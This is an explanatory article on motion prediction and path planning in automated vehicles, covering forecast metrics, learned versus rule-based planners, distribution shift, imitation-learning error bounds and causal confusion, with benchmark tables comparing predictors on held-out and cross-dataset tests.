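# Motion prediction and path planning in automated vehicles: wrong inference, distribution shift and human takeover

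## How does an automated vehicle predict other road users and plan its path?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. In many private cars, the software assists a driver who has to keep watching the road, while driverless taxis run with nobody at the wheel. Either way, the software has to estimate where everyone nearby will be in a few seconds, which is called motion prediction or trajectory prediction. A part of the software called the planner chooses a path and speed that keep the vehicle clear of them. Most motion prediction, and a growing share of planning, now uses models trained on recordings of past driving. These models can fail without warning on roads or in events that the recordings barely cover.

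### One junction, four steps

Suppose an automated vehicle (the "ego vehicle") is approaching a junction at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, with right of way. Traffic drives on the right. An oncoming car has stopped in the middle of the junction with its indicator on, waiting to turn left across the ego vehicle's lane.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design, in which engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate subsystems. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, where the waiting car is a box with a position, a heading and a speed of zero. Prediction forecasts each object's path. Planning uses those forecasts to set the automated vehicle's path, often as a handful of waypoints half a second apart, and control turns the waypoints into steering,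 throttle and brake commands. The whole process repeats a moment later with new sensor data.

Each part has a clear job, and engineers can usually see which one failed. Problems arise when one part passes information to the next. Guan and colleagues point out that a planner may work from simplified descriptions that leave out information the sensors picked up. If perception reduces the waiting car to a box, the planner never receives the angle of its front wheels, which would be very useful to a human driver.

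### What a predictor takes in and puts out

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divides a predictor's input into three parts: the recent tracks of all observed road users, a map of lane positions and connections, and a list of the road users whose future the predictor must forecast. For each road user on that list, most modern methods learn a conditional distribution, which *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025) writes as p(Y | X, C). Y is the future positions, X is the observed history, and C is the context, such as the map and the surrounding traffic.

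The output has to be a distribution because one past allows several futures. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left. The waiting car is even harder to predict, because its past two seconds of standing still look much the same whether it is about to turn or will wait for the ego vehicle to pass. Since the track barely helps distinguish the two, the model has to rely on the map, the other traffic and what drivers in the training recordings mostly did.

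In practice, a predictor outputs a few candidate paths, commonly six, each with a probability. For the waiting car, one candidate might have it stay where it is, another edge forward, and a third turn at once. Traffic rules can shorten the list, but Abdel Madjid and colleagues warn that drivers do turn from the wrong lane and run red lights, and a predictor that allows only legal paths will have no candidate for those moves.

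### How researchers score a forecast

To score a predictor, researchers give it the first seconds of a recorded scene and compare its candidates with what happened next. Navarro and colleagues use these four measures, among others, with six candidates per road user:

- minADE (minimum average displacement error): for each candidate, average its distance from the true path over all time steps, then keep the smallest of the six averages.
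- minFDE (minimum final displacement error): the same, but with the distance at the last time step only.
- Miss rate: the share of cases in which no candidate comes close enough to the truth. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026), a paper on map building and forecasting, sets the limit at 2.0 metres from the true endpoint.
- Brier-FDE: minFDE + (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gave to the candidate with the smallest final error.

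Suppose the waiting car turns across the lane. The predictor had assigned 5% to a candidate that turns and ends 0.8 metres from the car's true position, and 70% to one that stays put and ends 9 metres away. The other four candidates share the remaining 25%, and all end more than 0.8 metres away. The minFDE is 0.8 metres, so the case does not count as a miss. The Brier-FDE is 0.8 + 0.95², or about 1.70. It would have been 0.89 if the predictor had assigned 70% to the turning candidate.

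The confidence penalty therefore reflects the mistake, but it adds at most 1, and neither score includes the 9-metre error. A planner that weighs candidates by their probability will act mostly on the path that is 9 metres off. The probability-weighted final error in this example is at least 6.3 metres. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) classifies minADE, minFDE and miss rate as "confidence agnostic" metrics because they show whether the list included a good candidate, which is useful, but don't measure how much the vehicle would rely on it.

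### Rule-based and learned planners

Engineers write a rule-based planner's decision procedure by hand. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, built sixteen such planners from textbook parts. Each planner works in two stages. First, a path source provides a path, such as the lane's centre line or a searched path around parked cars. A trajectory method then sets the vehicle's speed along that path and how far it deviates from it, checking the vehicle's planned position at each time step against the forecast position of every other road user at that time.

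One of these methods, the s–t search, uses a grid with distance along the path on one axis and time on the other. It blocks every cell in which the ego vehicle would come too close to another road user's predicted position, then looks for the best-scoring speed profile through the free cells. Suppose the turning car is predicted to occupy the ego vehicle's lane between 35 and 45 metres ahead, from 2 to 4.5 seconds from now. To pass before it, the ego vehicle would have to cover 45 metres in 2 seconds, an average of 22.5 m/s. The planner instead yields, braking steadily at about 2.8 m/s² so that the ego vehicle takes 4.5 seconds to cover the first 35 metres.

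If the forecast has the car waiting, those cells stay free. The cheapest profile is to carry on at 14 metres per second, and the ego vehicle reaches the crossing zone after 2.5 seconds, just when the car is in it. The search did nothing wrong in either case. If the forecast changes one second later, 21 metres remain, and stopping short of the zone now takes about 4.7 m/s², which is hard braking. (In Look's own driving tests the s–t search was the weakest of the four trajectory methods, mainly because it barely accelerated from a slow start.)

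*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes a family of planners that generate candidate paths and use a cost function to pick the best one. The family includes PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that many comparisons use as a baseline. Rule-based planners are appealing because engineers can read the rules and work out why the vehicle braked. However, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Shift & Drift* that these planners need exhaustive tuning and often do badly in rare situations where many road users interact.

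Imitation learning replaces the hand-written procedure with a model that engineers train to copy recorded human driving. Its main attraction is that recordings are plentiful, but each one shows only what one driver did on one occasion. As Guan and colleagues observe, a driver turning across oncoming traffic may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues, and a model trained to output a single path can average these choices. Averaging waiting and going would stop the car halfway across the oncoming lane. Newer imitation planners therefore produce several candidate plans, or a distribution over plans, which brings back the problem of ranking them.

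A reinforcement-learning planner learns by trial and error in simulation, adjusting its driving to earn more reward for good outcomes. CaRL, the example in Canevaro and colleagues, is trained for progress, safety and comfort. Because the planner's own actions determine the situations it faces in training, it gets practice at recovering from its errors, which copying alone does not provide. Training requires a lot of computing, and it takes work to write a reward that does not encourage the wrong behavior.

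End-to-end models merge the steps. In the narrowest sense, the term means a single network that turns camera images into steering angles, but most current systems keep recognisable parts inside. UniAD, a much-studied model from 2023, has modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and planning, which its developers organised around the final plan. Merging the steps eases the problem of handing information from one to the next, but it may also make it harder to tell which part caused a failure. Both end-to-end and modular designs are on the road. In 2025, Abdel Madjid and colleagues described Tesla's predictor as an end-to-end model working from camera images and Waymo's software as modular, but cautioned that outsiders can hardly determine which algorithms Waymo runs in daily service.

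### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, and researchers measure how far it lies from the path the human driver took. The proposal does not change the rest of the recording. If the human braked for a turning car and the planner proposes to drive on, the test records an error of some metres but no crash. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the proposal, so the planner must plan its next move from the resulting situation. The other cars may replay their recorded movements (a non-reactive test) or respond to the ego vehicle (a reactive test).

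Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners differently. Look tested three planners, all using UniAD's perception, on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The average open-loop error was 0.735 metres for a simple planner that follows the lane and samples smooth variations around it, 0.871 metres for a more elaborate one that searches for a path around obstacles and then optimises it, and 0.947 metres for UniAD's learned planner. He then tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from real drives and inserts extra cars. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with collisions, clearance and comfort. The elaborate planner scored highest, at 41.8, followed by the simple one at 34.9 and UniAD's at 32.0.

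That reversal depends on the quality of the perception and the choice of scenarios, as well as on whether the test is open or closed loop. On nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator that supplies exact object positions and a detailed map, the simple planner led again, by 90.0 to 81.6. The reversal also does not show that hand-written rules beat learning in general, since seven of the sixteen textbook planners scored below UniAD's on HUGSIM and a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so UniAD's planner was at fault in those runs.

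Open-loop error is also a flawed measure because most cars keep roughly the same speed and direction over a few seconds. A model can therefore score well by extending the ego vehicle's own motion while making little use of the scene. Look cites a small network of this sort with a lower open-loop error than any of his planners.

Closed-loop tests also have gaps, because they can leave out road users who were hidden from the recording vehicle, as Canevaro and colleagues point out. When a planner leaves the recorded path and drives into an area that vehicle couldn't see, the simulator shows an empty road, and the planner looks safer than it is.

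### Distribution shift and the operational design domain

How well a trained model performs depends on how closely its training data matches the situations in which it is used. Researchers call a mismatch distribution shift, and describe a situation that the training data covers poorly as out-of-distribution. If x is what a predictor receives (tracks and map) and y is what the road users then do, the training recordings follow a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), and either factor can change.

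When p(x) changes, the vehicle meets inputs that were rare in the recordings, such as a five-armed junction or a street full of cyclists. The relation between inputs and behaviour may be the same there, but the model has had few examples to learn it from. When p(y | x) changes, the inputs look familiar but people behave differently. In a city where drivers habitually turn through small gaps, the waiting car has the same track on the same kind of map as in the recordings, but it turns where the recorded drivers would have kept waiting.

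A planner's own driving causes a further distribution shift. Human recordings show the states that human drivers get into. A planner that steers slightly differently reaches slightly different states, perhaps half a metre nearer the kerb. The recordings may hold few examples of how to recover from these states, so small errors can compound. The distribution of states under the planner, d_planner(s), therefore differs from the distribution under human drivers, d_human(s), even if the road and everyone on it stay the same.

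Moving to a new place tends to combine these shifts. Canevaro and colleagues test planners trained on North American and Singaporean recordings in four German cities and San Francisco, where the streets are new and there are far more pedestrians and cyclists. In Germany, local driving habits also differ. To study the planner's own drift separately, they add random disturbances to its acceleration and steering commands. Navarro and colleagues create a shift within an existing dataset. They rank its scenarios by one property, such as how demanding each is for the ego vehicle's safety, then hold back the top 15% as an "unseen" test set and train on the rest. The sensors and data format stay the same, so little besides the shift could explain a drop in accuracy.

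Manufacturers limit a system's exposure to unfamiliar conditions by declaring an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions in which they designed it to work. The term comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the engineering association SAE International. One of its examples is a system for fully access-controlled motorways in low-speed traffic and fair weather. A vehicle can be inside its operational design domain and still be outside its training distribution. A city-centre domain may include the five-armed junction even if the training recordings hold only three examples of it, and a police officer waving the waiting car through violates none of the domain's conditions.

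### Who has to respond when the system fails

SAE International also defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, by the role each party is expected to play, so a driver who stops watching a system that requires supervision is still the driver. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here.

At SAE level 2, the system controls steering and speed at the same time, and the driver supervises throughout. SAE assumes that such a system cannot recognise or respond to some events. If an oncoming car starts to cross the lane and the software does nothing, the driver has to notice and brake, even if the system gives no alert.

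At level 3 the system does all of the driving within its operational design domain, and the person in the seat may stop watching. That person must remain ready to respond to a takeover request, which SAE calls a request to intervene, and to obvious breakdowns such as a burst tyre. The system should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The turning car leaves less time than that. The system is responsible for avoiding it, because crash avoidance is part of the driving task at level 3 and above.

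A level 4 system must also handle its own failures. When something breaks, or the vehicle is about to leave its operating domain, the software brings it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop which can range from halting in the lane to pulling off the road. Anyone on board is a passenger. A person elsewhere may offer advice through remote assistance, but the software still controls the vehicle.

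These duties have two triggers, a system failure and an exit from the operational design domain. SAE defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Neither trigger clearly applies when the software forecasts a 70% chance that the waiting car will stay put at an ordinary junction in fair weather, because nothing has malfunctioned and the vehicle is still inside its domain. At levels 3 and 4 the system has to monitor its own driving, so a takeover request or a safe stop in such a case depends on the software detecting that its forecast is wrong.

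## Why do learned predictors and planners fail outside their training data?

Training fits a predictor or planner to recorded driving, so it constrains the model only in situations like the recorded ones. Elsewhere, the model can fail in several ways. A planner may steer into positions that the recorded drivers never reached, or brake in response to something that tends to accompany braking without causing it. A predictor may leave out a rare manoeuvre, assign high confidence to its forecasts in an unfamiliar scene, or fail to account for how other people respond to the ego vehicle. These faults need different tests because a test that exposes one can miss another.

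### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when a learned planner drifts away from the states that human drivers reached, its total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

Suppose the planner makes T decisions in a row. On the states that a human driver reaches, it departs from the human's action with an average probability of e per decision. Each step of the drive has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The bound then takes four steps:

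1. Until its first mistake, the planner is in states that the human would also have reached, so the error rate e still applies.
2. Over T decisions, the chance of making a first mistake is at most e × T.
3. After that mistake, the planner may be somewhere the recordings do not cover. Training puts no limit on its errors there, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds up to at most T.
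4. The expected extra cost compared with the human is therefore at most (e × T) × T, or eT².

If e = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the chance of a mistake is at most 10%. A mistake adds a penalty of at most 100, so the bound on the expected penalty is 10. A planner would reach that bound only if all its mistakes came at the very start. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected penalty is about 5. In both cases the penalty grows with T², so doubling the length of the drive raises the bound to 40.

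*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a planner on human drives, then let it drive. A human labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the training set, retrain on everything, and repeat. If the final planner errs with probability e on the states it reaches itself, and one error adds at most u to the total penalty for a drive of T steps, the extra penalty is at most uTe. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, this limit is 0.1 instead of 10.

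The improvement depends on u being small, which means that a good driver could quickly recover from the planner's mistake. A driver who is half a metre too close to the kerb can steer back within a moment. But a driver who is halfway across the path of an oncoming lorry may have no good action left, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to 10. The two error rates also differ, because DAgger's e is measured on the states the planner itself reaches, where low error may be harder to achieve. Both figures are worst-case bounds, so a real planner may do far better.

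DAgger also needs someone to label the new states. Canevaro and colleagues point out that this scales poorly to large driving datasets, because the recorded drivers are no longer available to label them.

If compounding error causes these failures, a planner should look accurate when researchers test it one decision at a time on recorded states, but stray further as a closed-loop run goes on. Pushing the vehicle off its path should also hurt a planner trained only on good driving more than one trained to recover. Canevaro and colleagues' noise tests fit that expectation: imitation planners drifted persistently, while the reinforcement-learning planner CaRL showed a loss of at most 8%.

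### The dispute over long drives

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that part of the penalty in the quadratic bound for plain imitation comes from training a model by counting its mistakes. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss instead, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the expert's actual action. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that action a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

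With this loss, Foster and colleagues prove that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T when the expert always does the same thing in the same state and one network decides at every step. If the total cost of a drive is capped regardless of its length, the extra cost need not grow with T. Under these conditions, DAgger-style correction has no general advantage over copying. They also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap to the expert did not widen as the tasks got longer.

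The main results assume that some setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly. No setting can do this if the human driver reacted to something the cameras did not resolve, as may happen with a pedestrian's glance. Recorded drivers also differ from one another. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when experts' actions vary, although they recover linear growth under a condition similar to a small u. They accept that correcting a model on states it reaches itself probably helps in practice, but say that existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

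Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that results like these rely on matching the expert's actions exactly. A model can pick the same chess move as an expert, but it will almost never output exactly the same steering angle. The paper constructs control problems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. Even there, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from demonstrations can make exponentially larger errors in use than on the expert's states. For illustration, a 1-centimetre deviation that grows by 5% per step reaches 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

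The proof uses two possible systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system's expert keeps it stable, but the same actions would destabilise the other system. Whatever policy the learner chooses will therefore amplify small errors in at least one of the two. The argument does not depend on the training algorithm, so it also applies to reinforcement learning from a fixed set of expert recordings.

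Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to limit this drift. A policy can commit to a short sequence of actions before using a new observation ("action chunking"), or draw its actions from a distribution whose shape changes with the state, as diffusion models do. More spread-out demonstrations also help because they cover the states around the expert's usual path. In a simulation of one of the constructed problems, a diffusion model drifted less than plain imitation, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Sending no control input eventually beat every learned policy, but only because that system settles without control, which a moving car can't be relied on to do. If a system is unstable without control, demonstrations alone are not enough for any method in the worst case.

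The follow-up paper *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) accepts that a better training procedure cannot remove the exponential error and studies action chunking and wider data collection instead. It also describes Foster and colleagues' setting as ill-suited to continuous control.

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the objection applies to driving more directly than the chess-like case does. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that bad systems exist, but their proof doesn't establish whether a car on a normal road is one of them. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its losses did not grow. Researchers can test for exponential growth in driving by running the same planner over different distances and plotting its deviation against time. Such growth would appear as a straight line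 on a logarithmic scale. They can also compare a planner that revises its path at every step with one that commits to short sequences, although a vehicle that follows a fixed plan for one second cannot react to a car that turns during that second.

### Copying the wrong cue

A planner can also fail because it learned the wrong reason for a correct action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks learning to drive from camera images. One sees the windscreen and dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other sees the same view with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driver closely, but the first may learn to brake when the light is on. If it does, it won't stop for a pedestrian when it drives by itself, because the light stays off until the brake is applied.

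Imitation learns p(a | x), the probability that a driver took action a when the input was x, but a planner needs p(a | do(x)), the probability that the driver would take action a if someone set x by hand. For example, the brake light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, but switching it on by hand would not make a driver brake. The recordings include no cases where someone did this.

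Normal driving data contains subtler cues like the brake light, especially the vehicle's own recent movements. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that trained two planners in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, one with the ego vehicle's past positions and one without. The planner with the history predicted held-out human actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, however, it covered little more than half the distance, needed 2.94 interventions on average against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Both collision figures had a wide spread, but it is striking that the planner with strictly more information did worse.

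*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which the previous action is a misleading cue. A driver's action is usually almost the same as it was a tenth of a second earlier, so a model that repeats its last action scores well on most of a recording. It goes wrong in the few moments that matter most for safety, when the driver starts to brake or turn.

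A related failure occurs after a stop. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording holds ten samples a second. The correct action is to stay put in 299 of the 300 samples, so a model that learns "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right 99.7% of the time but never sets off. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They measured it in CARLA, a driving simulator, by training planners on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations and counting the runs that failed because the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before the time limit. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data.

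As a partial remedy, they made the network also estimate its own speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space ahead and the state of the traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart. These planners are old, but *CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) still lists causal confusion among the main weaknesses of imitation planners.

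*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical sign of causal confusion as low open-loop error combined with poor closed-loop driving. Compounding error produces the same combination, so this sign can't distinguish the two. Removing an input and retraining the planner is a more specific test. If the retrained planner predicts human actions less well but drives better, the original planner was relying on the wrong cue. Researchers can also alter a suspected cue while leaving the real cause in place and see whether the output changes. The CausalAgents benchmark applies this idea to motion predictors.

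### Why a rare path can disappear

The waiting car from the earlier example may turn across the ego vehicle's lane. A predictor that outputs six candidate paths could include this turn, but its training may not have penalized leaving it out.

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 waiting cars, of which 10 turned across the lane, and the predictor has one candidate path left to place. Placing it on the turning path cuts the error in each of those 10 cases from 9 metres to 0.8, or by 82 metres in total. If the predictor instead uses it to describe the ordinary behaviour of the other 990 cars more finely, and this cuts the error by 10 centimetres per car, the total reduction is 99 metres. A training objective that adds up the distance to the closest candidate is therefore lower without the turning path, because it weights every metre of error equally, whether or not the error could lead the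 ego vehicle to crash.

Collecting more driving of the same kind doesn't change the comparison, because both totals grow in proportion. Codevilla and colleagues give a similar explanation for why planners trained on 10 hours of demonstrations beat those trained on 100 in most scenarios. They argue that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, which can dominate training when the variety of the data grows more slowly than its volume. Their simulated training town was small and repetitive, which probably made the effect stronger than it would be with recordings from a real fleet. Because they tested planners, their result only indirectly supports the same effect in predictors.

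A predictor may also keep the turning path but assign it a probability of 1%, which is correct for this training set. In a city where 10% of waiting drivers turn through such a gap, that probability is ten times too low, and a planner that weighs candidate paths by probability will barely slow down.

This failure barely changes average scores. If ten of 1,000 cars turn, a predictor that misses all ten adds only one percentage point to its overall miss rate. Testers have to score the rare manoeuvre separately, checking whether any candidate path came close and what probability it was given. A missing path suggests that the training objective or the number of candidates needs to change, but if a close path was given too low a probability, the predictor may only need better probabilities.

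### Why confidence need not fall in an unfamiliar scene

It would help if a predictor became less certain whenever it met something new. The usual way of producing probabilities doesn't ensure this. The network gives each candidate a score z, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

CarPlanner uses softmax to turn the scores of its candidate plans into probabilities. These always add up to 1, so they show how the candidates compare with one another but can't show that all of them are bad. If two candidates score 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88%. An unusual input could push the scores to 4 and 0, which would raise that probability to 98%, or move them closer together, which would lower it. Training corrects the scores only on recorded scenes, so it doesn't determine which of these happens.

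A predictor's confidence cannot reveal that drivers' behaviour has changed if the inputs still look familiar. In the city where drivers turn through small gaps, the predictor still gives a 70% chance that the waiting car will stay put, because the same input produces the same output.

A low predicted probability usually reflects ambiguity of a kind found in the training data, not unfamiliarity with the scene. An unfamiliar scene may even look easy. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a simple linear model to extract a driving network's intended path from its internal activity. The training data had no scenes in which the ego vehicle was the only one driving, which a person might expect to be the simplest kind. In one such simulation, the ego vehicle collided at around step 40, and its internal plan then stopped leading to the goal. When the other vehicles were driving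 too, it also collided, at around step 60, but it kept planning accurately and was back on the recorded path by step 80. This example comes from the 100 scenes with the largest performance gap, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. It is also only a tentative explanation that the model's planning depended on the presence of other traffic.

Training recordings can leave a model's behaviour in new places almost undetermined. Codevilla and colleagues trained two planners with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, and tested them in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town and weather. One planner crashed in far more runs, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger and ran out of time more often. Neither planner's confidence in its own output shows that the other would have acted differently.

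To test for overconfidence, researchers group forecasts by their stated probability and count how often they come true. If forecasts marked 70% come true 70% of the time in the training city but 50% of the time in a new one, the predictor is overconfident in the new city. Testing familiar and unfamiliar scenes separately helps, because many easy cases can hide a few badly overconfident forecasts.

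### Forecasts that leave out the ego vehicle

A planner that takes forecasts as fixed treats other people as obstacles that the ego vehicle can't influence. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that this makes a robot freeze in a crowd. The forecast for each pedestrian covers a wider area the further ahead it goes, until the areas merge and no path looks safe.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that more precise forecasts are not enough, because a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is heading. If a group walks towards it shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap, so the robot stops or takes a long way round. A human would keep walking, because people in crowds make room for each other.

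Trautman tested this in 488 robot runs through a university cafeteria. At densities approaching one person per square metre, a planner that modelled mutual avoidance did about as well as people steering the robot remotely. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing can be a safety problem as well as a nuisance because the robot's evasive moves can be dangerous, and one robot hit a wall while trying to make way. The results apply only partly to roads, where cars have lanes and rights of way, and where counting on another driver to make room at 50 km/h is far riskier.

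When merging onto a busy road, the ego vehicle may not find a long enough gap unless the driver behind the gap slows down. A forecast that ignores how other drivers respond to the ego vehicle is unlikely to include this. It can also make a gap look safer than it is. If the ego vehicle slows down as it approaches a junction, a driver waiting to turn may take this as an invitation to go, while the forecast still predicts that the driver will stay put.

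One response is to make the forecast depend on the plan a that the ego vehicle is considering, replacing p(y | x) with p(y | x, a). This can cause the opposite error, making the forecast too optimistic about the other driver. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports merging tests in which three planners with forecasts of this kind collided in 15–25% of runs because of such optimism. Another planner consistently overestimated the risk, and in a separate lane-merging test it completed 37.5% of its merges, against 75% for the paper's own method. Each test had only 20 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

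Causal confusion is one explanation for the optimism. In recordings, drivers mostly merge when they can already see that the other car is letting them in. A model trained on those cases learns that merging and yielding occur together, and may predict that merging will cause the other car to yield. A planner that relies on this prediction will pull out in front of a driver who has no intention of slowing down.

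It is less clear how much interaction matters in everyday driving. Zhang and colleagues tried updating their forecasts of other traffic at each step of the ego vehicle's planned path, saw no improvement, and went back to forecasting once at the start. They still reported the best results on nuPlan. But Canevaro and colleagues note that many planners earn high nuPlan scores by cruising well in simple scenes, so the benchmark may contain too few scenes where vehicles compete for a gap to show a benefit from updating the forecasts.

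Researchers can test whether a predictor accounts for other drivers' reactions by changing only the ego vehicle's plan and checking whether the forecast for the other driver changes, then whether real drivers respond the same way. To test for freezing, they can give the planner the true future paths of everyone nearby. If the car still doesn't move, better forecasts of the same kind won't help. A stationary car may instead have the inertia problem, which researchers can distinguish from freezing by removing the traffic. A frozen planner should then start moving, while one with the inertia problem may stay stopped.

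## How much accuracy do motion predictors lose under distribution shift?

Motion predictors usually become less accurate outside their training data, but how much depends heavily on what has changed. In tests that compare forecasts with recordings, the error at the end of the forecast has grown by less than a tenth in some cases and almost quadrupled in others. Some of that growth occurs because unusual scenes are often harder to forecast, and a predictor would make larger errors in them even if it had trained on thousands of similar ones.

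### Holding back part of one dataset

ControlledShifts, which Navarro and colleagues published in August 2026, uses about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Its four main predictors, AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR, are all transformers, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input to combine. For comparison, it also includes a simple baseline that uses only the past track of the vehicle it is forecasting, without the map or other traffic.

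Besides a random split, they held scenes back in three ways:

- Masked road users: they picked the scenes with the most road users whom human labellers had not marked as relevant to the ego vehicle, and deleted those road users.
- Safety-relevant scenes: they picked the scenes with the highest scores for possible conflicts with the ego vehicle.
- Unfamiliar layouts: they turned each map into a network of connected roads, sorted the networks into ten clusters by structure, and picked the most distinct clusters.

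The table shows how much minFDE, the final error of the best candidate path, changed between familiar scenes and the held-out ones.

| Predictor | Random split | Masked road users | Safety-relevant scenes | Unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | −1% | +27% | +21% | +37% |
| SceneTransformer | +1% | +23% | +8% | +17% |
| Wayformer | +1% | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| MTR | 0% | +21% | +11% | +8% |
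| Simple baseline | +1% | +12% | +3% | −5% |
| Mean | +0.6% | +21% | +11% | +13% |

Wayformer's error rose 21%, from 2.43 metres to 2.94 metres. Including the baseline lowers the means. For the four transformers alone, the means are 23%, 13% and 17%.

The familiar and held-out scenes differ, so these percentages may reflect how difficult the scenes are as well as how unfamiliar. In the test with masked road users, the baseline's error rose by 12%, although its input includes no other road users and so masking could not have changed it. The held-out scenes must have been harder for the baseline, so masking probably explains only part of the rise in the transformers' error.

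Navarro and colleagues held out clusters that were internally uniform and clearly separate from the rest, and these turned out to be sparse networks of long parallel roads where vehicles mostly drive straight. The training scenes had denser layouts with multi-lane junctions. The held-out roads were simpler, so the baseline, which only extends a vehicle's past motion, had slightly lower error on them, but the transformers' errors grew by 8% to 37%. Navarro and colleagues suggest that predicting motion there still requires accurate modelling of braking and accelerating. On a fast, straight road, a predictor that gets the direction exactly right but overestimates a car's speed by 0.5 metres per second will place the car 4 metres too far ahead after eight seconds.

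Wayformer was the most accurate of the five predictors that Navarro and colleagues scored, but it ranked fourth for stability. They score accuracy, which they call quality, by comparing a predictor's errors with the baseline's. They score stability by comparing its errors with those it makes when trained and tested on a random split. The baseline was the most stable, which makes sense because it ignores the map and the traffic, so changes to them cannot affect its predictions. Those predictions were still the least accurate of the five. The baseline's lowest final error on any of the held-out sets was 7.7 metres, while Wayformer's highest was 2.9 metres.

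A predictor can also lose accuracy in unfamiliar scenes and still get a good stability score, because the score counts familiar scenes too. Wayformer scored 1.03 on the safety-relevant split, where 1 means no change, even though its minFDE was 11% higher in the held-out scenes than in the familiar ones. Removing the riskiest scenes had made the familiar set easier, which offset the loss.

All of these results come from one dataset and one training run per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The MTR model had 27 million parameters instead of its original 60 million. AutoBot's figures look odd because, in the familiar scenes of the safety-relevant split, its average error along the path (2.91 metres) was larger than its error at the end (2.76 metres), although forecast errors normally grow over time. Without AutoBot and the baseline, the mean rises are 22%, 10%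 and 11%, so the losses don't depend on those two models.

### Moving to another dataset or city

A cleaner way to measure unfamiliarity is to keep the test scenes the same and change the training data. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converted three datasets to a common format and trained predictors on each. The datasets were nuScenes (32,000 vehicle trajectories), Argoverse 2 (180,000) and Waymo (1.8 million). Each forecast covered six seconds. The table gives the minFDE in metres for a full-size MTR.

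| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.33 | 3.89 | 6.72 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.10 | 1.68 | 4.04 |
| Waymo | 2.52 | 3.14 | 1.78 |
| All three | 1.81 | 1.61 | 1.78 |

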